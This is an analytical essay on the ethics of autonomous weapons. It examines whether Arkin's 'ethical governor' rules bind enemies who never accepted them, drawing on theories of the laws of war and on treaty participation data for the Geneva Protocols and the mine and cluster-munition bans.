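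Matthias's objection that one side wrote the rules is strong against the obligations but weak against the prohibitions. If the enemy could delete any of the robot's rules, it would delete the obligations, and the robot would then never fire. It would have no reason to delete a prohibition just because an American general wrote it.

Some prohibitions are exceptions, because the governor's last step chooses where to release the weapon, and a prohibition there can shift harm from one person to another. In the convoy scenario, a rule that excludes every release point close enough to damage the hospital leaves fewer points to choose from, and the best of those may be worse for the taxi. Its passengers can fairly ask why the hospital should come first. A good answer is that hospitals hold many people who cannot get away, and that the passengers may need one themselves. A rule that protected only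 buildings belonging to the attacker's friends would also be a prohibition, but there would be no such answer to give the passengers.

A restraint can also lead to deaths on the side that adopts it. Fighters whom an army spares at a funeral may ambush its patrol the next week. The soldiers in that patrol can demand a justification from their own government, which sent them and made the rule. The enemy still has no grounds to complain about the restraint, and its agreement is still not needed.

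A more serious difficulty is that people may take a list of prohibitions as approval of everything it leaves out. The law forbids excessive civilian harm, and a programmer who turns that rule into a table has to mark some levels of harm as permissible. The prohibition needs no consent from the people in the taxi, but they would be right to ask for reasons if someone claimed that killing them is ethical because the harm is not excessive.

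An attacker could tell the driver of the truck that soldiers may kill in self-defence. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* describes how warfare in which technology protects one side from danger challenges this answer. Writers have raised the concern especially since NATO's Kosovo campaign, and the spread of drones and AI systems has made it more pressing, because an aircraft with nobody on board has no life of its own to defend.

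Attacking the convoy may still defend other people. If the convoy is carrying shells to guns that are firing on a town, the attacker can cite the need to protect the townspeople, a reason the driver could understand even if he rejected it. But this justification depends on what the convoy is doing and perhaps on which side is in the right, and the rule to engage enemy convoys applies regardless of either. An officer who wrote the rule for one mission might have checked the facts beforehand, but then the justification would come from those facts, not from the rule.

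Defenders of the laws of war can reply that the permission to attack convoys is impartial because both armies have it. They are right, so Matthias needs more than a demand for impartial rules. Two duellists have the same permission to shoot, and we might think neither wrongs the other because both agreed to the duel. But a conscript who drives a truck may not have agreed to anything. Equal permission would justify his death only if his state's acceptance of the law could count as his own, or if something about his part in the war made him liable to attack.

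### From "not accepted by all" to "not valid for all"

The argument's fourth step infers that a rule is not valid for everyone because not everyone accepts it. This inference fails as a general principle. A militia leader may reject the rule against killing prisoners, but he still has sufficient reason to leave his prisoners alive, and they would have a complaint against him if he did not. If rejecting a rule were enough to escape it, this rule would not bind the people most eager to kill prisoners. The principle would also defeat Matthias's own position. No moral rule has everyone's acceptance, including any impartial rule that independent designers might write, so none would be valid for everyone.

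The step does hold for rules that rest only on agreement. If no one had ever treated a white flag as a sign of truce or surrender, a soldier would have no reason to stop firing when he saw one. Once both sides use the sign, he has a very good reason. The ban on killing people who have surrendered is different, because it protects them from a harm that would exist without any convention. So a critic cannot treat all the laws of war alike and conclude that they don't bind everyone because some people haven't accepted them. He has to ask of each rule what reason people would have to follow it if nobody had accepted it.

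A rule may be accepted by more governments than signed the treaty containing it, because a government that refused to sign may still support the same rule as customary law. Human Rights Watch cites Resolution 2444, which the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously in the late 1960s. The resolution recognised the immunity of civilians and required warring parties to distinguish them from combatants at all times. Its preamble applies these principles "in all armed conflicts", which Human Rights Watch takes to include civil wars. It would therefore be hard to argue that the rule of distinction, at least, belongs to one side. But the resolution is limited as evidence of acceptance, because only governments voted and rebel groups had no seat in the Assembly. Governments could also affirm a rule unanimously without having a sufficient moral reason for it.

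People can agree on the wording of a rule but disagree about what it requires. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Article 36, an organisation that works on the harm weapons cause, describes the rules on attacks as generally accepted but finds many open questions and disputes about how to apply them. Under one of these rules, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a legitimate target must presume that the person is protected. Enemies could all accept this rule, but a robot's programmers would still have to decide how much doubt counts.

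Suppose one army requires 95 per cent certainty before its robot may fire, and its enemy requires 99 per cent. If the software's estimates are accurate, the first army's robot may shoot someone who has a one-in-twenty chance of being a civilian, while the other robot must hold its fire. Both armies can say they follow the accepted rule. Which threshold applies matters greatly to a farmer standing in a field, but he has no say in setting either one.

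This version of the objection is better than the one in step 3 because it would hold even if everyone accepted the laws of war. It also fits Matthias's own words, since he accused the military of building in an interpretation of morality. The asymmetry between restraints and attacks applies here too. The farmer has no complaint if an army raises the threshold on its own authority, but if the army lowers it, it exposes him to a risk that it must be able to justify to him.

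### Replies on Arkin's behalf

Arkin's defenders can say that the objection would also apply to human soldiers, because one side writes their rules of engagement too. Few people conclude that every soldier who follows those rules acts unethically.

Matthias can accept this. A soldier may act ethically while he obeys his rules of engagement, but nobody would call him ethical just because he obeyed them. We also expect him to have a conscience, and according to the 2011 abstract, Arkin's concept overlooks the central role of conscience and dissent in morality. On this reading, much of the objection is to the word "ethical" in "ethical governor". If Arkin had presented the governor as a device for legal and military compliance, Matthias could still have called it dangerous, but the charge of confusing law with morality would have been much weaker.

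Arkin's defenders can also point to his aims. In the conclusions to his 2007 report, which Schneier on Security reproduces, he says his primary goal is to enforce the international laws of war. He hopes robots will reduce civilian casualties in line with the Geneva Conventions and the just war tradition. He wants the machines to fit "international and societal expectations", not just the preferences of the US Army. He also calls the robot's reasoning "bounded morality", which suggests he never meant to reproduce all of ethics.

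This defends the prohibitions well, because they come from the sources he names. It gives little support to the obligations to fire, which the Geneva Conventions do not contain. A morality can also be limited in the situations it covers and in the people to whom its rules give a reason. A robot that handles only attacks on convoys is limited in the first way, which need not worry anyone if it handles them well. Matthias is asking about the second limit, and narrowing the robot's task does not mean that its rules give the convoy's driver a reason.

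An article from NDU Press (2020), part of the US National Defense University, shows how naturally a military writer takes one side's point of view. The writer wants the Defense Department to reduce the moral hazards of AI systems so that their use conforms to "our moral commitments". Matthias might ask whose commitments these are. But one side's commitment can protect the other, as an army's promise not to torture prisoners does. The phrase would be more troubling if the writer gave it as the reason someone on the other side had to die.

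Arkin's comparison with human soldiers depends only on robots breaking the rules less often, whether or not the rules are impartial. Matthias was unconvinced when Reisener and Lehr put the comparison to him. He said that some customers in every shop are thieves, but nobody proposes that only machines should do the shopping. The analogy is rather weak, because a shop loses only some stock to shoplifters, and it would not be absurd to look for a replacement for soldiers if they killed civilians often enough.

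Other philosophers have challenged the comparison with human soldiers more strongly, including Ryan Tonkens in *The case against robotic warfare*, a 2012 response to Arkin. Arkin suggests that using autonomous weapons would be ethical as long as they distinguished legitimate from illegitimate targets better than people typically do. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow argues that this suggestion relies on a controversial, essentially consequentialist moral framework. On that framework, the better policy is the one with fewer wrongful deaths. Someone who thinks each killing must be justified to the person killed will not find that sufficient, because the fact that soldiers would have killed three civilians does not justify a robot in killing one. That person may still prefer the robot if the alternative really is three deaths, but would not call the remaining death ethical.

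Sparrow agrees that designers could avoid many mistakes about targets by confining autonomous weapons to narrowly restricted areas. This would help civilians whom a robot might otherwise confuse with fighters, but not the driver of an enemy truck on an empty desert road. The robot would identify him correctly and break no prohibition, but it would fire at him only because of an obligation that his enemy had written.

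## Whether the moral force of the laws of war depends on agreement

The laws of war allow each army to shoot the drivers of the other's supply trucks, and they forbid both to shoot farmers. Philosophers who support both of these rules disagree about why the rules bind. A third view, besides the agreement view and the individual-rights view, defends the rules as the best that anyone can follow in the confusion of battle. The disagreement matters most when a robot that obeys the laws of war meets an enemy who has rejected them.

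### Civilian immunity as a convention

George Mavrodes argued for the agreement view in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 1975. He was answering Elizabeth Anscombe, John Ford and Paul Ramsey, who had argued that because civilians are innocent, armies may not intentionally kill them. Mavrodes doubted that innocence could separate civilians from soldiers. A civilian may have campaigned for an unjust war and cheered when it began, while a conscript at the front may have opposed it. If "innocent" is defined to mean only "not taking part in the fighting", every civilian counts as innocent, but it is then unclear why innocence should decide whom an army may kill.

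Mavrodes asked his readers to imagine a statesman who wants to reduce the harm of war by replacing it with single combat. Each country picks a champion, the two fight, and the loser's country gives up whatever it would have given up after losing a war. One person would die instead of thousands. The plan would probably break down, because the losing country would still have an army and a strong temptation to use it. A less ambitious plan, in which the armies fight each other and leave everyone else alone, might hold. Mavrodes thought of civilian immunity as a convention of this kind, which replaces war with a more limited and less terrible way of fighting.

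The champion is no guiltier than his neighbours, so innocence cannot explain why the enemy may kill him and not them. The enemy may do so only because the convention designates him. Similarly, the line between soldiers and civilians can be worth defending even though it does not separate the guilty from the innocent.

It also means that the rule binds only under certain conditions. If one country sends its champion to the field and the other sends forty thousand men, the first country has no duty to act as if it were fighting a duel. A driver in Britain has a duty to keep left because other drivers do, and would have a duty to keep right if they all switched. On Mavrodes's account, the duty to spare civilians likewise binds an army only if its opponent is likely to observe the convention. An army whose enemy bombed cities would still need a just cause and could not inflict more suffering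 than that cause justified, but it would no longer have a special duty to avoid targeting civilians.

The analogy with single combat fails because sparing civilians saves lives even when only one side does it, whereas a country that relies on its champion while the enemy's army marches in saves nobody by its restraint. Someone who defends civilian immunity because it reduces suffering therefore has a reason to keep observing it even when the enemy does not. Mavrodes could answer that one-sided restraint may lose a war that ought to be won. This is sometimes true, but he would have to show it for a particular war, and he could not do so just by pointing to the enemy's crimes.

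A six-year-old whose country's air force has bombed an enemy city has not broken any convention herself. If her protection depended only on agreement, like the rule about driving on the left, her government could cancel it without asking her, and a pilot who aimed at her street would do her no wrong beyond the waste of a life. Most people think he would wrong her, and that he would have wronged her even before the convention existed.

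### Agreement as a source of permissions

Benbaji and Statman (2019), in *War By Agreement*, also base the rules of war on an agreement, which they describe as fair and beneficial to all parties. Their starting point differs from Mavrodes's. According to a review of the book, they hold that people have rights to life and bodily integrity that exist before any political system and that every such system must respect. People can change what they owe one another by freely accepting social rules. Benbaji and Statman use the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's definition of accepting a rule, which is to follow it and regard it as binding.

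An army that spares hospitals only because it fears reprisals fails one half of the definition, so it follows the rule without accepting it. A government that signs every treaty and then shells hospitals fails the other half, so it does not accept the rule either.

Benbaji (2008), in *A Defense of the Traditional War Convention*, had earlier compared soldiers with boxers. By agreeing to fair rules, boxers lose their right not to be hit by each other. A boxer who cripples his opponent to win violates no duty to him, even if the act was unjustified. Soldiers defending their country against an invasion likewise lose their right not to be attacked by the invaders, because they have accepted a rule that applies regardless of which side is just. They accept it because it is in their interest for soldiers everywhere to follow it. A recruit cannot know which side will be in the right in the next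 war, and he can be fairly sure that his own government will claim to be in the right.

Benbaji calls this consent "very indirect", and conscripts have hardly given it. Critics have also questioned whether any agreement could make an otherwise unjustified killing permissible. Others ask why the agreement needs two parties. If the benefits to a state are enough to justify its soldiers in fighting an unjust war, it is unclear what the other state's acceptance adds.

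### An opponent who refuses the rules or breaks them

Matthias's complaint that not everyone accepts the laws of war would weaken their moral force most if Mavrodes's version of the agreement view were right, because on that version the agreement creates the protection. Suppose a militia has never accepted these laws and says so openly. With no convention in force, the families in the militia's villages have no special immunity. An army fighting the militia must weigh their deaths as it would anyone's, but may attack them if the gain is large enough.

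On Benbaji and Statman's version, the agreement mainly creates permissions, so a refusal has almost the opposite effect. If the militia stays outside the agreement, everyone falls back on the rights they had before it. The children in the villages keep their right to life. The army loses the permission it would have had to kill the militia's fighters whether or not its cause was just, since the fighters never gave up any rights. It may still kill them in defence of itself or others if it is in the right, but not if it is the aggressor.

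The agreement protects some civilians who would otherwise be at risk. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher whom Benbaji discusses, describes a university scientist whose research, supported by the Department of Defense, brings a great advantage in an ongoing war. She may contribute more to the war than most soldiers do. If only individual responsibility counted, she might be a legitimate target in an unjust war, but the convention protects her simply because she is a civilian. An enemy who rejects the convention puts people like her in danger, but doesn't thereby endanger their children.

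Nearly every army sometimes breaks the laws of war, but a few murdered prisoners do not show that an army has abandoned those laws. Mavrodes's test is whether the opponent is likely to observe the convention, so applying it requires a forecast. The people making that forecast will be at war and will have a strong interest in finding that the enemy has released them from their duties.

Arkin's ethical governor lets an operator override a rule, so an army could easily practise this sort of moral reciprocity by switching off the rules that protect civilians after enough enemy violations. Someone would have to decide how many violations were enough, which reports to believe and when to restore the rules. If people keep their rights without an agreement, switching off the rules would be wrong even if all the reports were accurate, at least when the rules protect civilians who have no part in the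 war.

### McMahan's case against equal permissions

McMahan is the leading defender of the individual-rights view. Benbaji illustrates McMahan's argument with a bank robbery. An armed thief enters a bank, intending only to steal. The guard reaches for a gun to stop him, and the thief shoots the guard to save his own life. Nobody thinks the thief acted in legitimate self-defence. The guard had a right to stop him and did not lose his own right to life by trying to do so.

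McMahan thinks that a soldier fighting an unjust war is in the thief's position. His clearest case is a surprise attack on an army based in its home territory that has not mobilised and has no plans for war. Its soldiers threaten nobody when the first missiles land on their barracks. If the survivors shoot back, they are doing what the guard did. An invader who kills them cannot justify it by the threat they pose, because his own side's attack created that threat.

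The laws of war give this invader the same permission to fight as the soldiers he attacks. If he observes the rules, the enemy may take him prisoner but may not punish him for having fought. McMahan wants to keep this legal equality for now, because each side in a war claims to be in the right and would use a one-sided law against the other. But he denies that a legal permission gives the invader a moral one. On his view, the invader does wrong when he kills the defenders, even if his youth or his government's lies partly excuse him.

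Benbaji replies with a case about sleeping soldiers. A small elite unit launches an unjust attack that its government has kept secret. The defenders immediately respond by bombing a barracks where other soldiers of the aggressor are asleep. These soldiers knew nothing of the attack and joined the army when it was permissible to do so. On McMahan's view, either the defenders may not bomb the barracks or the soldiers inside may not defend themselves. Benbaji finds both answers hard to believe. He thinks the sleeping soldiers have lost their right not to be attacked, because they will presumably fight, but have kept their right of self-defence, because they are not to blame for the threat they pose.

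Benbaji uses an example to show that two people can have a right to kill each other. A pilot on the just side of a war is ordered by his superiors to bomb a munitions factory at the border. The bombing will save thousands of lives in the long run, but the explosion will kill civilians in a neutral country as a side effect. Benbaji thinks the pilot should carry out the mission. The civilians have done nothing to lose their right to life, so they may shoot him down, and he may then defend himself against them.

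The example is persuasive about the neutral civilians, less so about the sleeping soldiers, and less still about a man who drives a tank into his neighbour's country knowing that he has no business there. Benbaji argues that even this man may have no morally better choice, if refusing would not stop the war and civilians at home depend on him. But Benbaji accepts that his theory of self-defence does not cover every soldier, and he uses the agreement to cover the rest. He says the agreement would be invalid without support from that theory. So his case for the moral equality of soldiers needs both arguments, and McMahan can resist it by rejecting either.

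The part about self-defence is weaker for a robot, which has no life of its own to defend. One familiar reason for treating an unjust army's soldiers gently is that they are frightened people trying to stay alive, and this reason does not apply to a robot.

### Eggert on reasons that apply only to humans

Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, develops this thought into an argument about the law. She starts with killings that are lawful but, in her view, wrong. Russian soldiers in Ukraine act lawfully when they kill civilians as a side effect of an attack, as long as they do not intend the deaths and judge them necessary and proportionate to the military advantage. They may also lawfully target Ukrainian soldiers who have done nothing to lose their right to life. Eggert finds this morally absurd, because no harm can be proportionate to an unjust goal.

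She nevertheless thinks there are good reasons for the law to give both sides the same permissions. It is often hard to establish whose cause is just. In battle, soldiers can seldom work out who still has a right not to be harmed. Some soldiers fight under duress, and some believe lies, like the Russians whose government told them they would be liberating Ukraine from "fascist monsters". A law that forbade them to defend their lives would be unfair.

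Eggert then points out that robots are neither innocent nor culpable. They do not experience the battlefield, so fear or confusion cannot make it too hard for them to do the right thing. The law makes allowances for human beings, and she sees no reason to extend them to machines. A robot that never broke the laws of war could therefore still take part in "morally wrongful killing on a massive scale".

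Eggert considers the objection that autonomous weapons are mere weapons. The officer who sends one may mistakenly believe in his cause, intend no harm to civilians and judge the expected harm proportionate. If the law rightly lets such an officer order an artillery strike, it is not obvious why it should treat him differently when he sends a robot. She replies that a justification for letting humans inflict these harms does not necessarily justify automating them.

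That is true, but it leaves open which of the reasons carry over to robots. An officer can believe his government's lies just as easily when he deploys a robot as when he deploys a platoon, and it is still hard to establish whose cause is just. But a robot does not need to defend its life, and an officer at a desk may have hours to think about a decision that a soldier at a checkpoint makes in two seconds. So Eggert's argument counts against some of the permissions that soldiers now have, especially those that allow for panic or for the soldier's own safety. It does not show that every reason for equal treatment disappears when a machine does the shooting.

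Eggert wants lawmakers to ask whether autonomous weapons can spare people who have a moral right not to be harmed. She would keep the legal ban on attacking civilians, and suggests international human rights law as a natural starting point. She thinks even strict human control would be inadequate, because it could still allow killings that are lawful but wrong. She does not take a final position on banning the weapons completely.

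A rule based on these rights would be hard to apply to the people who most need it. A government that sends robots across a border will not program them to conclude that its invasion is unjust. The rule could still be morally correct, since theft is wrong even when the thief denies that he is stealing. But whoever wrote it would need some way to enforce it against states sure of their own innocence.

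### Law as the best rule for battle

In *Limiting the Killing in War*, Dill and Shue (2012) take a position between basing the moral force of the laws of war on agreement and basing it on individual rights. They agree with McMahan that the laws do not follow individual rights closely, but unlike him, they do not think that rights can supply workable rules for battle. Many people who fight are unsure or wrong about whether they have a good reason to fight. They also face their opponents mainly as representatives of the other side and cannot know each one's moral position. A soldier who sees three men with rifles behind a wall cannot tell that one is a volunteer, one is a conscript and one is there only because the militia is holding his family.

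Dill and Shue conclude that no one in combat can adjust their conduct to the rights of each adversary. They think rules presented as doing so will in practice permit soldiers to harm people who are not fully liable to be harmed, while implying that these people have no grounds for complaint.

Dill and Shue's alternative relies on military necessity, drawing on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of states declared that the only legitimate object of war was to weaken the enemy's military forces. On that assumption, soldiers on both sides may use the force needed to do this and must avoid harming everyone else as far as they can. A soldier can follow this rule without knowing who started the war or who deserves to be hurt. Dill and Shue claim that the rule limits the killing better than trying to judge each man would, but they do not claim that the men behind the wall have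 lost their rights.

A speed limit works in a similar way. Thirty miles an hour is too slow for some drivers on an empty road and too fast for others in fog, but a town is likely to be safer if everyone obeys the limit than if all drivers trust their own judgment. So drivers have a moral reason to obey the limit, even though nobody thinks driving becomes wrong at exactly that speed.

A defender of individual rights can grant all this and still say that someone has wronged the dead man whose family was held hostage, because even the best available rule may permit a wrong. Uncertainty also varies greatly between people. The general who planned an invasion knows things that his drivers do not, and he can hardly claim to be uncertain about his own reasons. Dill and Shue can accept both points, because they defend the rules as a way to limit what happens in wars, not as proof that the killing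 is just. Their view therefore supports only a modest claim about robots. A robot that obeys the laws of war follows the best available rules, but the people who built it cannot infer that those it kills have no complaint.

This middle view extends to machines more easily than the excuses that Eggert lists. Better sensors might show a robot that a man is carrying a camera rather than a gun, but no sensor will show whether he volunteered, whether he believes in the war or what the militia has done with his family. The ignorance that Dill and Shue describe comes from the kind of facts involved, and only partly from smoke, noise and haste, so a robot needs a rule that works without those facts as much as a soldier does.

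### The martial contract and machines

Skerker and colleagues use an agreement between combatants to argue against autonomous weapons. They begin with a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. A foreign police officer does not violate the rights of a tourist who obeys him, because he is protecting the people who live there and she has reason to let him. Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers similarly give up the right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who represent a basically just state and follow the norms of war. In return, they gain permission to target those enemies. Volunteers accept this arrangement by taking the job, so they need not state their agreement. Skerker and colleagues say that the case of conscripts needs a more complex argument, which their paper does not give.

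They then argue that only someone who can have duties can receive a permission of this kind. Having duties requires more than following rules. Such a person must understand moral rules as moral and be able to judge when not to use a right. A landlord entitled to evict a tenant may decide to wait because the tenant has fallen ill, and a soldier entitled to shoot may likewise decide not to. Skerker and colleagues think that people learn the value of another life partly from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine has neither experience, so it could not receive the permission even if it acted exactly as a good soldier would.

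On this argument, the officer who sends the robot cannot pass on his permission to target either, whether to the robot or to trained dogs or children. Similarly, a client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive may not hand a business negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. If the argument is right, every soldier whom a robot targets is an illegitimate target.

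Skerker and colleagues aim to explain why many people find the prospect of killer robots grotesque. They do not claim to settle whether armies should ever use such robots. One of the three admits that he does not share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist. Their argument can still be tested, because it must count against autonomous weapons without also counting against weapons that soldiers on both sides have long accepted.

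Guns cause no difficulty because the soldier, not the rifle, targets the enemy. Artillery causes none either, though this is less obvious because the crew may fire at map coordinates without seeing anyone or knowing how many people are there. An observer has still found the target, a commander has approved it and the crew has aimed at it, so human beings who can have duties have made every choice about where the shell will land.

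The answer is the same for long-range missiles. Skerker and colleagues discuss a missile officer on a submarine who will never see the people he kills. He makes the targeting decision himself and can grapple with its weight, because he knows that their lives matter to them as his does to him. He can know this without knowing anything about them except that they are human beings.

But the officer who releases a robot over a battlefield can also understand that it will kill people whose lives matter as much as hers. The difference is that the missile officer chooses a particular base or ship, while she chooses an area and a kind of target and leaves the machine to find the individual targets. The contract can forbid her choice and allow his only if it requires a human to select each target.

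Mines make that requirement hard to defend. An engineer buries an anti-vehicle mine in a road, and three days later a truck drives over it. No human selected the truck, and the engineer may have been asleep when the mine exploded. Like the robot's officer, he chose a place and a kind of target, roughly anything heavy enough to set off the fuse. If the contract requires a human to select each target, his mine violates it. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but a main complaint against those is that they explode under soldiers and children alike, which has nothing to do with whether a mine can have duties.

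Skerker and colleagues can exempt mines from their objection because they accept that a machine too simple to follow the rules of war is only a means, so the person who uses it does the killing. On that basis, the engineer kills the driver and no permission has to pass to the mine. They object to sophisticated machines, which can tell targets apart, recognise surrender and apply the law. These machines do enough for the officer to count as having handed over the task, but they cannot understand its moral importance.

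This solves the problem of mines but has an odd result. If an engineer improves a crude robot in stages, teaching it to recognise first an ambulance, then a white flag and then a wounded man, at some stage it becomes sophisticated enough for the contract to forbid its use. A soldier whom the crude model would have killed while he was surrendering benefits from the improvement, yet the contract objection applies only to the later model. Skerker and colleagues could rightly say that other principles forbid the crude model because it attacks indiscriminately, but that does not explain why the officer loses her own permission when her weapon gets better at sparing people.

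They do have a good reply to the claim that a machine able to follow the rules must be a moral agent. They distinguish mistakes of moral judgment from mistakes about facts, such as taking a camera for a gun, and from failures to act in time. A machine with no moral understanding could break fewer rules than soldiers do because it made fewer factual mistakes and failed to act in time less often. But this shows only that the robot is not a moral agent, not that the officer has stopped being the person who targets. Similarly, an accountant may not send his client's papers to another firm, but he may run the figures through software, and the client has not transferred any right to the software. The argument depends on whether a robot is more like the other firm or the software, and its lack of moral understanding makes it look rather more like the software.

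On Benbaji's account of the agreement, soldiers accept rules about what the other side may do to them. Those rules can allow some weapons and forbid others, as boxing allows gloves and forbids knives, and the weapons themselves do not have to receive anything. The parties could accept robots, or refuse them as they refused poison gas. Whether the agreement covers machines would then depend on what the parties have accepted, not on any theory of the machine's mind.

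### A robot facing an enemy who rejects the rules

Suppose a robot programmed with the laws of war patrols a valley held by the militia described above, which now also shoots its prisoners. It comes across a farmer in his field, a militiaman with his hands raised, and another guarding a roadblock with a rifle.

On Mavrodes's view, the militia's conduct removes the special duty to spare the farmer, and presumably the surrendering man too, if his protection also rests on convention. The robot's commander would then have no such duty to keep those rules active. He might keep them anyway, because killing either man would achieve little, or because he hoped the militia would start taking prisoners in return. Benbaji and Statman's theory gives the farmer much better protection, since he had a right to life before any agreement. The surrendering man threatens nobody for the moment, so he also has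 a strong claim to be spared. But the guard at the roadblock has not accepted the rule that lets enemies attack each other regardless of their cause, so the people who sent the robot can justify killing him only by the danger he poses and by their own right to be in the valley.

The contract that Skerker and colleagues describe covers irregular fighters only if they wear uniforms, carry their arms openly and obey the norms of war. These militiamen shoot prisoners, so it does not cover them, and an officer who sends a robot against them seems to break no agreement. The objection that autonomous weapons breach a contract between combatants is therefore weakest when the enemy rejects the rules, though the officer would still need some other justification for killing the guard.

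For McMahan, it makes no difference whether the militia has accepted anything. The farmer keeps his rights unless he has done something to lose them. The guard may be defending his village against an unjust occupation, in which case the robot's owners wrong him by killing him, or he may be helping to terrorise the village. The robot's sensors will detect the same rifle in both cases. Eggert's standard would require the robot's designers to spare people who have kept their rights. So if the designers cannot tell which sort of guard he is, they have a reason to build a robot that waits.

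Dill and Shue would have the robot spare the farmer and the man with raised hands, because the militia's crimes don't reduce the number of lives this restraint saves. If killing the guard is necessary to weaken the militia's forces, Dill and Shue's rule permits the attack but does not imply that he has lost his right to live. If the militia's fighters began to dress as farmers, the robot's owners would need better evidence before treating anyone in a field as a fighter, and the disguise would not give them a reason to shoot farmers.

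## How widely the laws of war are accepted

The militia in the valley openly rejected the laws of war, which is unusual. Most governments accept them in some ways but not in others. The United States has never joined the treaty that spells out proportionality, yet it tells its forces to obey the rule. Ukraine has joined the ban on anti-personnel mines but uses them anyway. So the answer to Matthias's complaint depends on whether we judge acceptance by treaty signatures, customary law, how states interpret the same words, or what people believe and how armies behave. Acceptance matters most on the agreement view, but anyone may want to know which of a robot's rules its enemy would recognise.

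### The Geneva Conventions and their Protocols

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 have 196 parties, including every member of the United Nations, according to Wikipedia's *List of parties to the Geneva Conventions*. Joining them does not mean consenting to every prohibition in Arkin's governor, because the Conventions contain only some of those prohibitions. They mainly protect the wounded, prisoners of war, medical staff, hospitals and civilians in enemy hands. According to ICRC's *Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of 1949*, they leave gaps on the conduct of combatants and on protecting civilians from the effects of the fighting. The governor's rule about hospitals therefore comes from treaties that every state has joined, but its rules on distinction and proportionality in attacks do not.

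Governments wrote those two rules into Protocol I of 1977, which covers international wars. Protocol II, from the same year, covers civil wars in much less detail, and Protocol III of 2005 adds a protective emblem alongside the red cross and red crescent. In June 2024 the three had 174, 169 and 79 parties, according to the ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024). Wikipedia now lists 175, 170 and 80, after one state joined all three in 2025.

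Almost nine in ten states have accepted Protocol I, but they hold a smaller share of the world's population, because four of the five most populous countries (India, the United States, Indonesia and Pakistan) have not joined. Israel, Iran and Turkey have not joined either. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States, Pakistan and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, while Israel, India and Turkey did not sign it. China, Russia, Britain and France are parties.

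President Reagan gave the American reasons for rejecting Protocol I in 1987, when he told the Senate that it was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". He objected to two clauses. One treats a people's fight against colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime as an international war. The other lets irregular fighters, in some situations, keep combatant status even if they don't distinguish themselves from civilians until shortly before an attack. Reagan thought these clauses would reward terrorists and endanger the civilians they hid among. Israel had cast the only vote against the clause on liberation wars. India and Turkey have both fought separatist movements that might have invoked that clause, which probably made the Protocol less attractive to them.

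These objections concern who counts as a lawful fighter. None is based on a right to aim at civilians, so not joining Protocol I is poor evidence that a state rejects the principle of distinction.

Membership can also overstate acceptance, because some states joined on conditions. Argentina declared, in a text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, that it did not read the clauses on armed forces as weakening the distinction between regular forces and others. Britain went much further when it ratified in 1998. It said that if an enemy deliberately and seriously attacked British civilians, Britain would consider itself entitled to take measures the Protocol otherwise forbids, as far as necessary to make the enemy stop. A British robot could be released from some prohibitions because of what the enemy did, much as Mavrodes's convention would allow.

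### The clause that released everyone

Matthias's objection would have been very powerful against the older treaties. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare applied only between parties, and only if every belligerent was a party. Lawyers call this the general participation clause. Serbia and Montenegro had signed the Convention but never ratified it, so on a strict reading it did not bind any of the great powers in the First World War, even toward one another.

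The general participation clause treats the rules as a bargain among the belligerents. States wanted it because none wished to fight under restrictions that an enemy's ally ignored. They dropped it for prisoners and the wounded in 1929, but the convention on prisoners still protected only soldiers whose own states had joined, and the Soviet Union had not. German officials used this as an excuse for their treatment of Soviet prisoners, of whom about three million died. When Admiral Wilhelm Canaris protested in 1941 that general principles of law still protected the prisoners, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel replied that his objection came from a chivalrous idea of war, whereas this war was "the destruction of an ideology".

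In the areas they cover, the 1949 Geneva Conventions ended the rule that a treaty on war bound its parties only if every belligerent had joined it. Parties promise to respect the Conventions "in all circumstances" and remain bound to one another even if another belligerent has not joined. They must also apply the Conventions to a non-party that accepts and follows them. A state may leave, but if it gives notice while at war, its withdrawal takes effect only after peace is made.

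One side's violations do not release the other from the laws of war. Normally, when one party seriously breaks a treaty, others may suspend it, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. The Hague rules originally applied only if every state in the war had ratified them. The Nuremberg tribunal held that by 1939 all civilised nations recognised the rules as customary law, so they applied regardless of who had ratified them.

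### Withdrawals from the bans on mines and cluster munitions

In 2025 and 2026, five countries became the first to leave the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) still counts 162 parties, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the states that have never joined, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

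Poland's reason is close to the one behind the old clause. It argues that obeying humanitarian limits while Russia ignores them creates a dangerous military imbalance. The Polish parliamentarian Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska told reporters that mines would appear on Polish soil in any conflict, so the only question was whether they would all be Russian. She may be right about the military value of mines, but a Polish mine is as dangerous to a Polish child as a Russian one. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the 2025 mine casualties whose status researchers could establish.

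Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty bars states from withdrawing during a war. In July 2025, Ukraine announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and Ukraine still fully bound. It also reports that Ukraine has produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including types that drones can drop.

Lebanon, by contrast, joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, while fighting was going on in the country, after citing its security situation for years as an obstacle to joining. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that mined land affects at least 200,000 people there. Danger therefore does not lead every government to the same decision. Lebanon's long experience of living with mines after armies have left may explain some of the difference.

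In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty banning cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area. The treaty has 112 parties, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it, according to Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron*. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts all 124 as members, which makes the ban look somewhat more widely accepted than it is. At least five countries used the weapons in 2025 and 2026, including Russia and Ukraine, and none of the five had signed the treaty.

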